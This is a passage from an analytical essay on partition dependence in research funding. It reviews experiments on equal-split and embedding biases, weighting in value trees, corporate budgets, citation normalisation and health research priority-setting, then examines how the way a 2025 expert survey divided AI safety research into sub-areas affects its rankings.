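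Research funders also have good reasons to spread money, since returns may diminish as an agenda grows and nobody knows which agenda will work. These reasons support funding several agendas, but they don't justify giving interpretability a larger share because someone has listed its parts separately. Suppose a funder thinks interpretability deserves 20% of a budget with five lines, and it is then split so that it takes up seven of 11 lines. A funder who starts from equal shares per line and adjusts halfway toward that 20% would give interpretability 42%. One who adjusts three-quarters of the way, like the decision analysts, would still give it 31%.

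Whether a division is equal also depends on the unit. Langer and Fox described two $20,000 portfolios of Apple and IBM stock to graduate students. One held equal dollar amounts of each stock, and the other held equal numbers of shares, although an IBM share cost much more. Most students preferred equal dollars when the descriptions were in dollars, and equal numbers of shares when the descriptions were in shares. A safety funder who divides money equally among agendas could end up with quite a different portfolio from one who divides research posts equally, because some agendas need far more computing power per researcher.

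Experience and clear preferences weaken partition dependence. When students chose three bottles of wine from a list grouped by grape or by region, the grouping had less influence on those who had bought more wine in the past year. In another experiment, MBA students who rated snacks before choosing were less affected by how the snacks were grouped. But Langer and Fox found that self-rated knowledge had no effect on how people divided savings, perhaps because their students had similar backgrounds. AI safety experts may be less influenced by grouping than most of these participants on subjects they know well, but panel members usually have to rate many areas outside their speciality.

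### Paying for a whole and for its parts

Economists often survey people about how much they would pay for public goods that have no market price, such as a cleaner lake. In 1992, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published an experiment in which people said they would pay about as much for a narrow good as for a broader one that included it. They telephoned adults in the Vancouver area and asked one group about a broad package of environmental services, which included disaster preparedness. They asked a second group only about disaster preparedness, and a third only about equipment and trained staff for rescue work. The first two groups then said how much of their money should go to the narrower goods.

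| Good | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $50 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $10 | $50 | – |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $1 | $16 | $25 |

The median offer for disaster preparedness alone was as high as the median offer for the whole package that contained it. For rescue equipment and staff, the median offer was $25 when people considered them separately and $1 when they considered them as part of the package. This is the embedding effect, in which the value people place on a good depends on whether they judge it alone or as part of something broader.

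Kahneman and Knetsch argued that people were stating what they would pay for the moral satisfaction of giving to a good cause. In support, they found that one group's ratings of how satisfying it would be to give to various causes predicted how much other people would pay for them. Helping with disasters may feel about as satisfying as helping with disasters, parks and clean water together, so people offer no more money for the broader good.

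A survey by William Desvousges and colleagues around the same time found a similar pattern with numbers. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from ponds of waste oil, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000.

Some economists blamed the surveys. V. Kerry Smith objected that Kahneman and Knetsch had described the goods too vaguely for people to know what they would get. The bird survey described its three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so people may have reasonably concluded that all three were small. In 1995, Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell reported that people offered more for a broader good in a survey designed to make the difference clear. Better descriptions can therefore help, although a higher offer for the broader good does not show that the increase is large enough.

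Others replied that ordinary economics predicts embedding. Alan Randall and John Hoehn showed that it can arise in the demand for everyday market goods, because people have limited budgets and one good can substitute for another. Suppose a household would pay $25 for one improvement in public safety, and each further improvement is worth half as much as the last. Six improvements are then worth about $49 in total, and the sixth adds less than $1. The household could therefore value rescue equipment at $25 on its own and at less than $1 at the end of the list without making a mistake.

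Diminishing value can explain the fall from $25 to $1, but it explains the two answers of $50 less convincingly. It would mean that people who had paid for disaster preparedness got almost nothing more from wildlife protection, parks and clean water, which are hardly substitutes for it. A fixed budget for good causes would explain the answers better, but they would then mostly measure what people can spare rather than what the goods are worth.

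In AI safety research, two methods of catching a deceptive model are substitutes, so a panel could be right to value both together only slightly more than one. But interpretability and tests for biological-weapons capability protect against mostly different dangers, so a panel that valued the pair no more than either one alone would probably be making the mistake that Kahneman and Knetsch described.

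Experts who rate options aren't paying for them, so moral satisfaction may have little influence on their answers. But the scales they use can produce a similar result. O'Brien and colleagues used a five-point importance scale, so an agenda that includes 20 techniques rated 2 can score at most 5, which is only two and a half times the score of a single technique.

### Language models as judges

Funders can also use language models to score options, and the models may have picked up human errors from their training. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths collected models' probability estimates for sets of related events, such as A, B, and both together. The estimates often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's errors. This is a reason to suspect that models also show unpacking effects, but it is weak evidence about how a current model would divide a budget, because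 models have improved a great deal since then and dividing a budget is a different task from estimating probabilities.

Testing a particular model is easier than testing a panel of people. A funder can give the model one list with interpretability on a single line and another with its seven sub-areas on separate lines, repeat both many times, and compare the totals. Using a fresh conversation each time prevents the model's answers to one list from influencing its answers to the other, whereas people who had already seen one list might try to be consistent on the second. The funder should test fixed budgets and separate ratings independently, because a model could be consistent on one and not the other.

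### Too little allowance for breadth

Splitting an area into several items usually raises its combined share of a fixed total. In the embedding effect, people value a broad option hardly more than one of its parts. Both could happen if people give each item a similar amount and adjust too little for how much it includes.

Experts who split points equally among the listed options can undervalue or overvalue an agenda, depending on how finely the list divides it. Suppose they have 100 points to allocate among interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control, and interpretability deserves 40. An equal split gives it 25, which is 15 too few. If the organisers replace interpretability with seven sub-areas, the list has ten lines and the sub-areas get 70 points in total, which is 30 too many.

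This may not be the whole explanation. Diminishing value could produce embedding without any such habit, and moral satisfaction has no obvious role in estimates of where a stock index will close. The habit also gives no reason to expect separate ratings, which have no fixed total, to rise when someone splits an option.

If raters barely notice extra breadth, a wider agenda also loses much of its advantage in a ranking by total value. This can be harmless for a funder with another $1 million to spend, because a rater who ignores breadth may estimate marginal value more accurately than one who gives a large field credit for its size.

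## Records of real decisions: applied analyses, company budgets and research evaluation

Apart from the pension records, most of the evidence on splitting comes from experiments in which people had little at stake. People making real decisions may think harder and get help from an analyst, which could weaken the effects of splitting, but office politics or having to use a list somebody else wrote could strengthen them.

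### Value trees in 61 applied analyses

Marttunen and colleagues collected 61 value trees from published analyses of environmental and energy decisions in 25 countries. The most common subjects were water management (22 cases) and energy planning (15). Stakeholders or experts provided the weights in most cases. The cases included 230 sets of weights, some from individuals and some averaged over a group.

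Only five of the 61 real value trees had the same number of criteria in every branch, and on average the largest branch had about three times as many as the smallest. To test whether this affected the weights, Marttunen and colleagues took 103 sets of weights from 23 lopsided trees and compared the average weight per criterion in the smallest and largest branches. The average was higher in the smallest branch in 71% of the sets, which would be very unlikely (p < 0.001) if neither branch had an advantage.

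In 20 sets of weights, the single most important criterion belonged to an objective that did not itself have the highest weight. In 17 of those 20, the criterion was in the smallest branch.

Marttunen and colleagues call this pattern asymmetry bias. It can arise when people weight a tree level by level and pay too little attention to how many criteria each branch contains. Suppose a safety funder gives feasibility and risk reduction a weight of 0.5 each. Feasibility has two equally important criteria, cost and available staff, so each gets 0.25. Risk reduction has six, including loss of control, so each gets about 0.08. Cost therefore counts three times as much as loss of control, although nobody compared the two directly.

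Asymmetry bias is different from splitting bias. Researchers have mostly studied splitting bias by having people weight all the criteria at once, but only one of the 59 papers behind the applied cases says that its participants did this. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence on whether splitting bias occurs in practice, though they suggest that the usual way of avoiding it is prone to asymmetry bias.

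The 71% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what unbiased people would have done. The statistical test compares it with 50%, which is the right comparison only if a criterion in a large branch is typically as important as one in a small branch. But an analyst may divide an objective into many criteria because it is complicated or easy to measure rather than because it matters more, in which case each criterion should get less weight. In the safety example, the funder's weights are correct if feasibility and risk reduction are equally important, and mistaken if all eight criteria are equally important.

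The records also don't show that the shape of a tree caused the weights, because nobody assigned the trees at random and nobody knows how the participants would have answered with a different tree. Environmental objectives, for example, had an average weight of 0.38 and economic objectives 0.22. The average tree had more environmental criteria than economic ones (5.7 against 3.1), which may have raised the environmental weight. But the stakeholders' priorities could also explain the difference, since many of them cared especially about the environment and few would have had to pay for the project. Cost had a slightly higher average weight as a main objective than as part of a broader one (0.15 against 0.10), but analysts may put cost at the top of the tree when they expect it to matter most.

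The sample has other weaknesses. Marttunen and colleagues chose the cases partly to cover trees of different sizes, and 14 were Finnish or Swiss cases they already knew. One case contributed 25 of the 103 sets of weights, and many contributed only one. Sets from the same case share a tree and usually an analyst, so the sample contains less independent evidence than the p-value assumes.

### No general pull towards equal weights

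The same records show little sign that people give every objective the same weight. Marttunen and colleagues examined 96 sets of weights from ten cases with two to four main objectives. On average, the most important objective had a weight of 0.43 and the least important 0.15. The two weights were within about 20% of each other in only 5% of the sets. If people had spread weight evenly, the highest and lowest weights should also have risen and fallen together across sets, but the correlation was weak (0.196, p = 0.056).

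A weaker pull toward equal weights could still exist. Under the adjustment formula from the value-tree experiments, someone who starts with equal weights on three objectives and adjusts only halfway can't give any objective a weight below 0.17. The average lowest weight was 0.15, so if most of these trees had three main objectives, halfway adjustment doesn't describe a typical participant well. Someone who adjusts three-quarters of the way can go as low as 0.08, which is compatible with the records.

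People can have strong views about which objective matters most and still ignore how many criteria each one contains. This could explain why the weights were so unequal even though the number of criteria in a branch appeared to matter so much. In about a third of the 103 sets from lopsided trees, the largest and smallest branches had roughly the same total weight. In the rest, the totals differed more, but usually not by enough to make up for the difference in the number of criteria.

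These were serious decisions, and the participants often had clear interests in the outcome, which may explain why they weighted criteria less equally than students did in some experiments. Safety funders also have strong views, so they may be at little risk of weighting every criterion equally. They could still overlook a comparison between two criteria in different branches, because level-by-level weighting doesn't include one.

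### Money for business units

A company with several business units has to divide its investment budget among them. Earlier research found that such companies tend to move money from units that perform well to units that perform poorly. The usual explanation was a conflict between headquarters and unit managers, who want money for their own units whether or not that is its best use.

Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, proposed that these subsidies come from a more general tendency to divide money equally. They linked this tendency to partition dependence and to some pension savers' habit of putting the same amount into each fund.

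Suppose a company has $120 million to invest. Its strong unit deserves $80 million, and its two weak units deserve $20 million each. If headquarters starts from equal shares and moves each unit halfway to the amount it deserves, the strong unit loses $20 million to the others, even if no one lobbies. If the company then splits the strong unit into two equal ones and allocates the money the same way, the two new units together recover half of that loss.

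| | Deserved share | Three units | Strong unit split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong business, in total | $80 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| Each weak unit | $20 million | $30 million | $25 million |

Company records can show that weak units receive more money than their results seem to justify, but this pattern has several possible causes. Managers of weak units may lobby harder because they have more to lose. Headquarters may expect a weak unit to recover, or returns in the strong unit may diminish as it receives more money. Even a reorganisation that splits a unit would not show which cause is responsible, because it can also create a second manager who argues for a larger budget.

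Bardolet, Lovallo and Rumelt (2010), in *The hand of corporate management in capital allocations*, compared companies that have several businesses with companies that have only one. Companies with several businesses invested in underperforming ones more often, but the researchers found no evidence that the extra money made these businesses more likely to become profitable. This counts against the idea that headquarters was good at spotting which weak businesses would recover. The comparison doesn't distinguish between office politics and a habit of dividing money equally as explanations, because a company with one business has no rival businesses to placate or divide money between.

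Companies may also have spent the money less badly than it looks. In a doctoral dissertation, Vieregger (2013) asks whether companies really allocate capital so inefficiently and, separately, why they subsidise weak units. The answer to the first question depends on how researchers measure a unit's prospects, and managers may know more about those prospects than anyone reading the company's accounts.

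Bardolet, Brown and Lovallo (2017) point out in *The Effects of Relative Size, Profitability, and Growth on Corporate Capital Allocations* that companies often decide how much each unit gets by comparing it with the others. An AI company dividing staff or computing power among its safety teams is in much the same position. If it splits one interpretability team into three, interpretability might get more resources, because managers start from equal shares per team or because three team leaders now ask for more. The company evidence is less relevant to a philanthropic funder choosing among outside applicants, since the applicants don't take part in its budget meetings. Companies can also eventually see which units made money, so a mistaken equal split may be easier to recognise among business units than among safety teams.

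### Citation scores at different scales

Universities and governments often use citations to compare research. Raw counts favour fields in which papers have long reference lists, so analysts usually normalise them by field. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, give the most common formula:

normalised score = citations a paper received ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

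A score of 1 is average for the field. Suppose a paper on citation analysis has 12 citations, and the average is 6 for information science as a whole but 15 for citation analysis. The paper scores 2 when compared with all of information science and 0.8 when compared only with other work on citation analysis.

In 2005, Zitt and colleagues tested how much the level of comparison affects the rankings of real papers. They compared the citations that articles from 1998 received over four years with those of other articles at five levels: all of science, a large discipline, a sub-discipline, a speciality and a single journal. The rankings changed substantially from level to level, as did which articles counted as the most cited, a common measure of excellence. Zitt and colleagues thought each level offered a legitimate perspective, so they did not consider these changes a defect in the scores.

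The effect also reaches whole universities. In *The impact of classification systems in the evaluation of the research performance*, Perianes-Rodriguez and Ruiz-Castillo (2016) ranked 500 universities by the share of their articles that were among the 1% most cited in their field. They did this once with 236 fields made up of journals and once with 5,119 narrower fields that an algorithm built from citations between individual articles. Both rankings used articles published from 2005 to 2008 and the same citations.

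| University | Rank (top-1% share), 236 fields | Rank (top-1% share), 5,119 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 1 (3.77%) | 1 (3.86%) |
| Rice University | 3 (3.47%) | 29 (1.98%) |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 59 (1.58%) | 7 (2.75%) |
| National University of Singapore | 77 (1.40%) | 191 (1.08%) |
| Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya | 325 (0.69%) | 141 (1.18%) |

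Rice ranks 56 places above the London School when fields are defined broadly and 22 places below it when they are defined narrowly. A university can fall like this if its best papers are in a heavily cited speciality, because those papers stand out in a broad field but less so among papers on the same subject.

Of the 500 universities, 164 moved by more than 50 places and only 61 moved by five or fewer. The two rankings were still similar overall, with a correlation of 0.90. Large moves are easier in the middle of the list because the scores there are close together. With narrow fields, only 0.12 percentage points separate the 200th university from the 250th. The changes for Rice and the London School are much too large to be explained by close scores.

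Perianes-Rodriguez and Ruiz-Castillo compared these results with an earlier ranking based on the top 10% of papers. The choice of fields mattered less there, moving 81 universities by more than 50 places. This suggests that a funder looking only for the very best projects should worry more about where the boundaries are than one looking for good projects in general.

Breadth may not explain all of the movement in the ranking, since the broad fields group journals and the narrow ones group individual articles. The study's journal version, published in 2018, therefore added a comparison between sets of 1,363 and 5,119 fields produced by the same algorithm. The ranking changed less than in the first comparison, but the changes were still large.

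Narrower units of research seem to be more sensitive to the choice of fields. Waltman and van Eck calculated the share of papers in the top 10% for different parts of one large European university, first with about 250 fields and then with about 4,000:

| Part of the university | Number | Share that moved by more than 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Faculties | 13 | 0% |
| Departments | 36 | 5.6% |
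| Research groups | 130 | 14.6% |

A research group has fewer papers than a faculty, so changes in the scores of a few papers matter more. In a faculty, gains and losses are more likely to cancel out. For the same reason, a rating of one safety technique is probably more sensitive to the choice of comparison group than a rating of a whole agenda.

The problem also affects measures other than citations. *Measuring open access publications* (2023) describes a score for how much of a country's research is free to read, adjusted for what is normal in each field. Turkey scores 1.19 with narrow subject categories and 0.97 with broader disciplines, so whether it is above or below average depends on how broadly fields are defined.

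### Is there a correct scale?

Very broad and very narrow fields both cause problems when citation counts are normalized by field. Ruiz-Castillo and Waltman (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators using algorithmically constructed classification systems of science*, argue that many standard subject categories are too broad because they combine specialities with different citation habits. *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (2013) describes how each paper is increasingly compared with itself as fields become narrower. A cited paper that is alone in its field always scores 1, whether it has ten citations or a thousand.

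Waltman and van Eck explain why no calculation can find the right level in between. Information science receives fewer citations than the life sciences, so it seems fair to correct for the difference. But within information science, papers on measuring research receive more citations than papers on libraries, and within research on measurement, papers on citation analysis receive more than papers on co-authorship. Correcting for every such difference would eventually remove everything the score was meant to measure. Whether a difference between two topics is a distortion or a real difference in influence depends on the purpose of the evaluation, so they call the choice of level a normative decision.

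Comparing the scores with another kind of judgement can at least rule out some levels. *Calibrating the zoom* (Adams, Gurney and Jackson, 2008) compared the citation scores of British research units with grades from expert reviewers. According to Waltman and van Eck's summary, scores that compared papers with others in the same journal hardly matched the grades, while scores based on broader fields matched significantly better. One reason could be that getting into a good journal is itself an achievement, and comparing a paper only with others in that journal removes the credit for it. The grades are not a perfect standard either, because the reviewers worked in panels that somebody had defined by field.

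Other researchers have responded by warning readers about the uncertainty. Haunschild, Daniels and Bornmann (2021), in *Scores of a specific field-normalized indicator calculated with different approaches of field-categorization*, used one formula with six ways of dividing science into fields. They advise against comparing scores or rankings without knowing in detail how the fields were classified. Robinson-Garcia, Vargas-Quesada and colleagues (2024), in *Errors of measurement in scientometrics*, evaluated more than 8,000 institutions using 23 classifications and propose reporting a level of uncertainty with each result.

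These reversals come from judging each item relative to a group and then changing the group. They don't require human bias, since a computer does the scoring. Safety reviewers do something similar if they grade each proposal against others of its kind. Suppose a probe project would do 6 units of good per $1 million, while the average interpretability project would do 8 and the average safety project 4. It is below average for interpretability but above average for safety research. If a funder has separate panels for each agenda and then combines their grades in one list, the probe project could rank below a project that does less good but comes from a weaker agenda.

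The sizes of the citation effects don't carry over to safety funding, because citations record attention that a paper has already received, and a safety funder has to estimate the effects of work that nobody has done yet. A funder could also avoid the problem if all the panels could reliably answer the same question about the same resources.

### Breadth in health research priorities

Health researchers have long ranked ideas for future work. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method for doing this appears in more than 200 published studies, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*. The method's three levels, from broadest to narrowest, are avenues, options and questions.

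Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, describes where the ideas come from. The organisers ask dozens of experts for their best ones, then merge similar ideas and remove duplicates, which typically leaves 100 to 200. The experts score these with yes-or-no answers, which they can leave blank if they don't know enough. There are five standard criteria:

- whether research could answer the question
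- whether the research would lead to an effective intervention
- whether that intervention would be deliverable, affordable and sustainable
- how far it could reduce the burden of disease
- whether it would improve equity

Blank answers don't count towards a score, and an idea's overall score is the average across the criteria. Funders or members of the public can give some criteria more weight.

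Averaging the scores limits how much an idea can gain from being broad. Only one of the five criteria concerns the size of the benefit, so with equal weights it accounts for a fifth of the total score. A whole programme on oxygen therapy for childhood pneumonia might score higher on this criterion than a single research question, because it could prevent more deaths, but lower on whether research could answer it. The two effects could cancel out, or either could be larger.

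Blank answers can also affect broad and narrow ideas differently. Suppose 40 experts score a safety list in this way. For interpretability, 35 answer and 28 say yes. For a specialised kind of probe, only 10 answer and 8 say yes. Both score 80%, but the probe's score is less certain. It also comes from the few people who know the technique, some of whom may work on it.

The organisers strongly influence how broad the items are before anyone scores the list. For *Research Priorities to Improve the Management of Acute Malnutrition in Infants*, a core group drew up a long list, then rephrased and combined overlapping ideas until it had 60 questions in three categories. For *Setting global research priorities for integrated community case management (iCCM)*, which concerns treatment by community health workers, an advisory group chose the final questions at a two-day meeting. Merging overlapping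 ideas keeps duplicates from taking up several places in the ranking, but each merger also makes an idea broader.

Merging two ideas can raise or lower their score, depending on how experts judge the merged idea. Suppose 60% of experts think one idea is answerable, and 60% think the same of another. The merged idea will score between 60% and 100% if experts say yes when either part seems answerable, and between 20% and 60% if they say yes only when both parts do. The exact score depends on how many experts think both ideas are answerable.

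Published exercises provide some evidence that context matters, but little evidence about breadth. In 2009, the World Health Organization used the method to set priorities for five major causes of child death. Between 13 and 45 experts scored each list, which contained between 61 and 156 ideas. All five exercises largely favoured research on health policy and health systems, such as how to make better use of existing treatments. Rudan finds this unsurprising because the aim was to reduce deaths urgently. Similarly, a safety panel thinking two years ahead may prefer applied techniques, while one thinking twenty years ahead may prefer a broad agenda.

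The World Health Organization then presented the ten highest-ranked ideas for each cause to people from funding organisations. Sixteen of them ranked the ideas from 1 to 10 by how likely their organisations were to fund them, and divided an imaginary $100 among the most fundable. An equal division among ten ideas would have given each $10, but the average amounts ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, so the funders as a group had strong preferences. Because the money was imaginary and nobody tried a different list, their answers don't show whether splitting an idea in two would have increased its total.

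Later research on the method has mostly examined how much experts agree. Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with about 45 to 55 scorers, and that newer exercises use confidence intervals and look for groups of experts who score differently. A larger panel helps average out mistakes that differ between experts, but it would not remove any tendency most of them share to score broad ideas too generously.

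No published exercise seems to have given experts broad and narrow versions of the same idea to see whether the scores differ. Such a test is less necessary when organisers sort ideas by level and rank questions only against other questions. But ideas on the same level may still differ considerably in breadth, since a five-year research option can involve two researchers or two hundred.

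## Surveys and ranked lists of AI safety research

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch rated AI research areas by how helpful and how neglected they were. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Both lists reflect their authors' own judgement. O'Brien and colleagues combined ratings from 53 experts in a 2025 survey, and they published enough detail for anyone to check how much the ranking depends on how the list divides the field.

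### How the 2025 survey worked

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting mainly with people who had written typical work in each of the 105 sub-areas. About one in ten responded. Each respondent chose one or more of the 20 categories that matched their expertise, then rated the sub-areas in those categories. They could skip any sub-areas they didn't know well.

Experts rated how strongly they agreed that solving a sub-area would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance), and that another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress on it (tractability). Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score they call "promise", and ranked the 76 sub-areas that had at least three ratings on both questions.

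### Why multiplying doesn't cancel breadth

In the ITN formula, an agenda made of ten equal parts scores the same as each part, because the same money solves ten times as large a share of the part. The survey's scales don't work this way. An importance rating measures how strongly someone agrees that the reduction in risk would be significant, so the whole agenda might get a 5 and one part a 4, although the whole is worth ten times as much. The tractability rating isn't a percentage either. It depends on what the rater counts as significant progress:

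| What the rater has in mind | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agenda, where progress on any part counts | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Whole agenda, where only progress on most of it counts | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| One part | 4 | 5 | 20 |

A research agenda can rank above or below one of its own parts, even if $10 million would do the same amount of good in either. The breadth of the items could therefore have raised some scores in the survey and lowered others.

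The fixed budget also works against any option, broad or narrow, that needs more than $10 million. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights, had the joint third highest importance rating (4.75) but ranked 44th for promise because its tractability rating was only 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage such work, list it separately, and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. If the survey had asked about $100 million over five years, the order might have been quite different even if respondents' views of the research were the same.

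### Broad and narrow entries side by side

The ranking includes wide areas of research alongside single methods:

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 | 14–15 |
| Transparency | 4.13 | 3.63 | 14.95 | 29 | 8 |
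| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 69 | 10 |

Transparency includes documentation, tools for auditing models, and ways of reporting uncertainty, and evaluation methodology is similarly broad. Debate and RLAIF, which uses feedback from AI systems to train a model, are individual methods. Breadth does not reliably raise scores, since the narrower weapons evaluations score well above both broad areas.

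Single methods may have scored lower. The survey's scalable oversight category contains four: debate, RLAIF, iterated distillation and amplification, and recursive reward modelling. Their average promise is 11.5, compared with 13.7 for all 76 sub-areas. But experts may have had doubts about these four in particular. AI companies were already using RLAIF, for instance, so another $10 million might not have seemed very useful.

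The breadth of some entries is also hard to judge. Weapons evaluations are one kind of evaluation, but the entry covers four kinds of weapon that require quite different expertise. "Debate" could mean one training method or a whole programme of theory and experiments. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure breadth, so anyone who wants to correlate it with promise would first have to rate all 76 entries for breadth, ideally without seeing their scores.

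### Six of the top ten

O'Brien and colleagues report that six of the ten most promising sub-areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The six cover weapons, deception, cyber capabilities, hidden capabilities, groups of interacting AI agents, and cyber threats from advanced models.

This count depends on how finely the survey divides evaluation. Suppose a merged entry receives the average score of its parts:

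| How the list presents the six evaluation areas | Places in the top ten | Rank of the merged entry |
|---|---|---|
| Six entries, as published | 6 | – |
| Weapons, deception and cyber capabilities merged | 4 | 2 |
| All six merged | 1 | 3 |

The experts' ratings put evaluation near the top regardless of the number of entries. But "six of the top ten" makes evaluation sound much more dominant than "third" does, although both descriptions come from the same ratings.

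Dividing another area into separate entries would also change how many of the top ten places each area holds. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents is fourth, with a score of 19.70. If the survey had listed monitoring separately for agents that write code, browse the web, manage money and run experiments, and each had scored 19.70, monitoring would hold four of the top ten places and evaluation would hold five.

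Some of the published entries also overlap. O'Brien and colleagues cite the same 2024 work by the UK's AI Security Institute as an example for three of the six entries: weapons evaluations, cyber evaluations and the study of cyber threats. The respondents didn't see these examples. A funder who supported one large cyber evaluation project might reasonably count it towards two of the top ten priorities.

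### Ranking the categories

The experts rated only sub-areas, but the published scores can be used to rank categories too. The table below does this with a new calculation that O'Brien and colleagues did not report. It gives the average and highest promise among each category's ranked sub-areas. Five categories are missing because none of their sub-areas had enough ratings.

| Category | Ranked sub-areas | Average promise (rank) | Best promise (rank) |
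|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific evaluation | 3 | 19.8 (1) | 20.22 (2) |
| Multi-agent interactions | 6 | 17.5 (2) | 18.35 (5) |
| Science of evaluation | 5 | 16.5 (3) | 18.59 (4) |
| AI agents and single-agent risks | 4 | 16.0 (4) | 19.70 (3) |
| In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 3 | 15.8 (5=) | 21.25 (1) |
| Choosing values for AI | 5 | 15.8 (5=) | 18.00 (7) |
| Interpretability, explainability and transparency | 7 | 13.5 (7) | 17.50 (8) |
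| Robustness | 5 | 13.4 (8=) | 17.00 (9) |
| Hardware and infrastructure security | 7 | 13.4 (8=) | 15.67 (10) |
| Cybersecurity for AI models | 6 | 12.8 (10) | 18.06 (6) |
| Training and fine-tuning | 7 | 12.4 (11) | 15.20 (11) |
| Scalable oversight | 5 | 11.8 (12) | 14.35 (12) |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 10.8 (13) | 11.25 (14) |
| Theory and provable safety | 6 | 10.7 (14) | 13.06 (13) |
| General understanding of deep learning | 4 | 6.6 (15) | 8.89 (15) |

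The two rankings are similar, with a correlation of about 0.90. Most categories move by one place or not at all. The category of in-context learning, reasoning and scaling moves the most, from joint fifth to first. Its best sub-area, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, has the highest promise score of all 76 sub-areas, but another scores only 8.56.

Having more entries doesn't seem to have helped categories much on either measure. The three categories with seven ranked sub-areas all place between seventh and eleventh, while the two with the highest top scores have only three each. Adding up promise scores would put interpretability second and domain-specific evaluation eleventh, mainly because interpretability has seven ranked entries and domain-specific evaluation has three. Promise scores don't measure an amount of good, so these totals have no clear meaning.

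A category's position can still depend on where the survey places a single sub-area. The best sub-area in cybersecurity is the study of cyber threats from advanced models, which could just as easily be in domain-specific evaluation. Moving it there would drop cybersecurity from sixth to eleventh when categories are ranked by their best sub-area, and from tenth to twelfth when they are ranked by average.

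O'Brien and colleagues also compare categories by counting how many of their sub-areas rank near the top. They say that all the multi-agent sub-areas are in the top 30, and that domain-specific evaluation is the only other category for which this is true. But all five sub-areas of the science of evaluation are in the top 25, and one of the four sub-areas of domain-specific evaluation, tests of whether AI can do AI research, had too few ratings to be ranked.

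None of these figures measures the experts' opinion of a whole category. For interpretability, the average of 13.5 and the best score of 17.50 are two guesses at the score it would have received if it had been listed as a single item.

### Other explanations for the ranking

Each ranked sub-area had between 3 and 16 raters, which is one reason to be careful with the ranking. Three people rated the importance and tractability of weapons evaluations. If one of them had given one point less on both questions, the entry would have fallen from second to fourteenth. The same change by one of the 16 people who rated work on hidden capabilities would have moved that entry only from sixth to ninth.

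Entries with few raters are more common at the extremes, as one would expect if noise matters. Six of the top ten and seven of the bottom ten had four or fewer importance ratings, compared with 16 of the 56 in between. But noise isn't the only possible reason. Respondents chose whole categories, so the same few people often rated several related entries. All four sub-areas on the general understanding of deep learning had three raters and are in the bottom ten. Those raters may have been unusually harsh, or the work may really do little to prevent severe harm.

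Comparisons within a category are less affected by who did the rating. About ten people rated both debate and RLAIF, so the large gap between their scores probably isn't due to one group rating more generously than another. A comparison between debate and weapons evaluations depends much more on who chose each category.

Respondents also decided for themselves which topics they were qualified to judge. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of them because they had published in these areas, and people may overrate their own subject. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how often this happened. Any such bias could favour narrow techniques more than broad areas, since people who know a technique well may be more likely to have worked on it. However, RLAIF scored low even though specialists in it were among the invited researchers, so inviting specialists doesn't guarantee a high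 rating.

The missing categories are fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. They contain 24 of the 29 sub-areas that O'Brien and colleagues excluded for lack of ratings, so their absence isn't evidence that experts considered them unimportant. The survey also deliberately left out governance, and respondents suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list.

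Evaluation quite possibly deserved its high ranking. Between 14 and 16 people rated each of the five sub-areas in the science of evaluation, so its third place by average rests on more opinions than most other places in the ranking. Work on hidden capabilities also had some of the strongest agreement. O'Brien and colleagues note that a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues also found support for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Another list might have given evaluation fewer places near the top, but there is no good reason to think it would have put it near the bottom.

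Raters didn't obviously disagree more about broader sub-areas. Their scores for these should have varied more if they pictured very different work when they read a broad description. Evaluation methodology and metrics, which is broad, was among the five sub-areas with the most agreement, while the much narrower tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing was among the five with the least.

### A security agenda with two top tens

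*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a related set of options by two measures. Researchers from the research institute RAND and the AI security company Irregular led the study. They began with interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68 after a workshop. Fourteen experts at the workshop rated each project's importance, and seven other experts estimated the effort it would take. Two researchers then searched for existing work on each project.

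The formula for cost-effectiveness was

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The two lists had only one of the original projects in common, protocols for assessing and auditing the security of AI companies and systems. Some of the others show how different the lists are:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
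| Confidential computing (protecting models and data while in use) | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| AI-specific incident response | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Online hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

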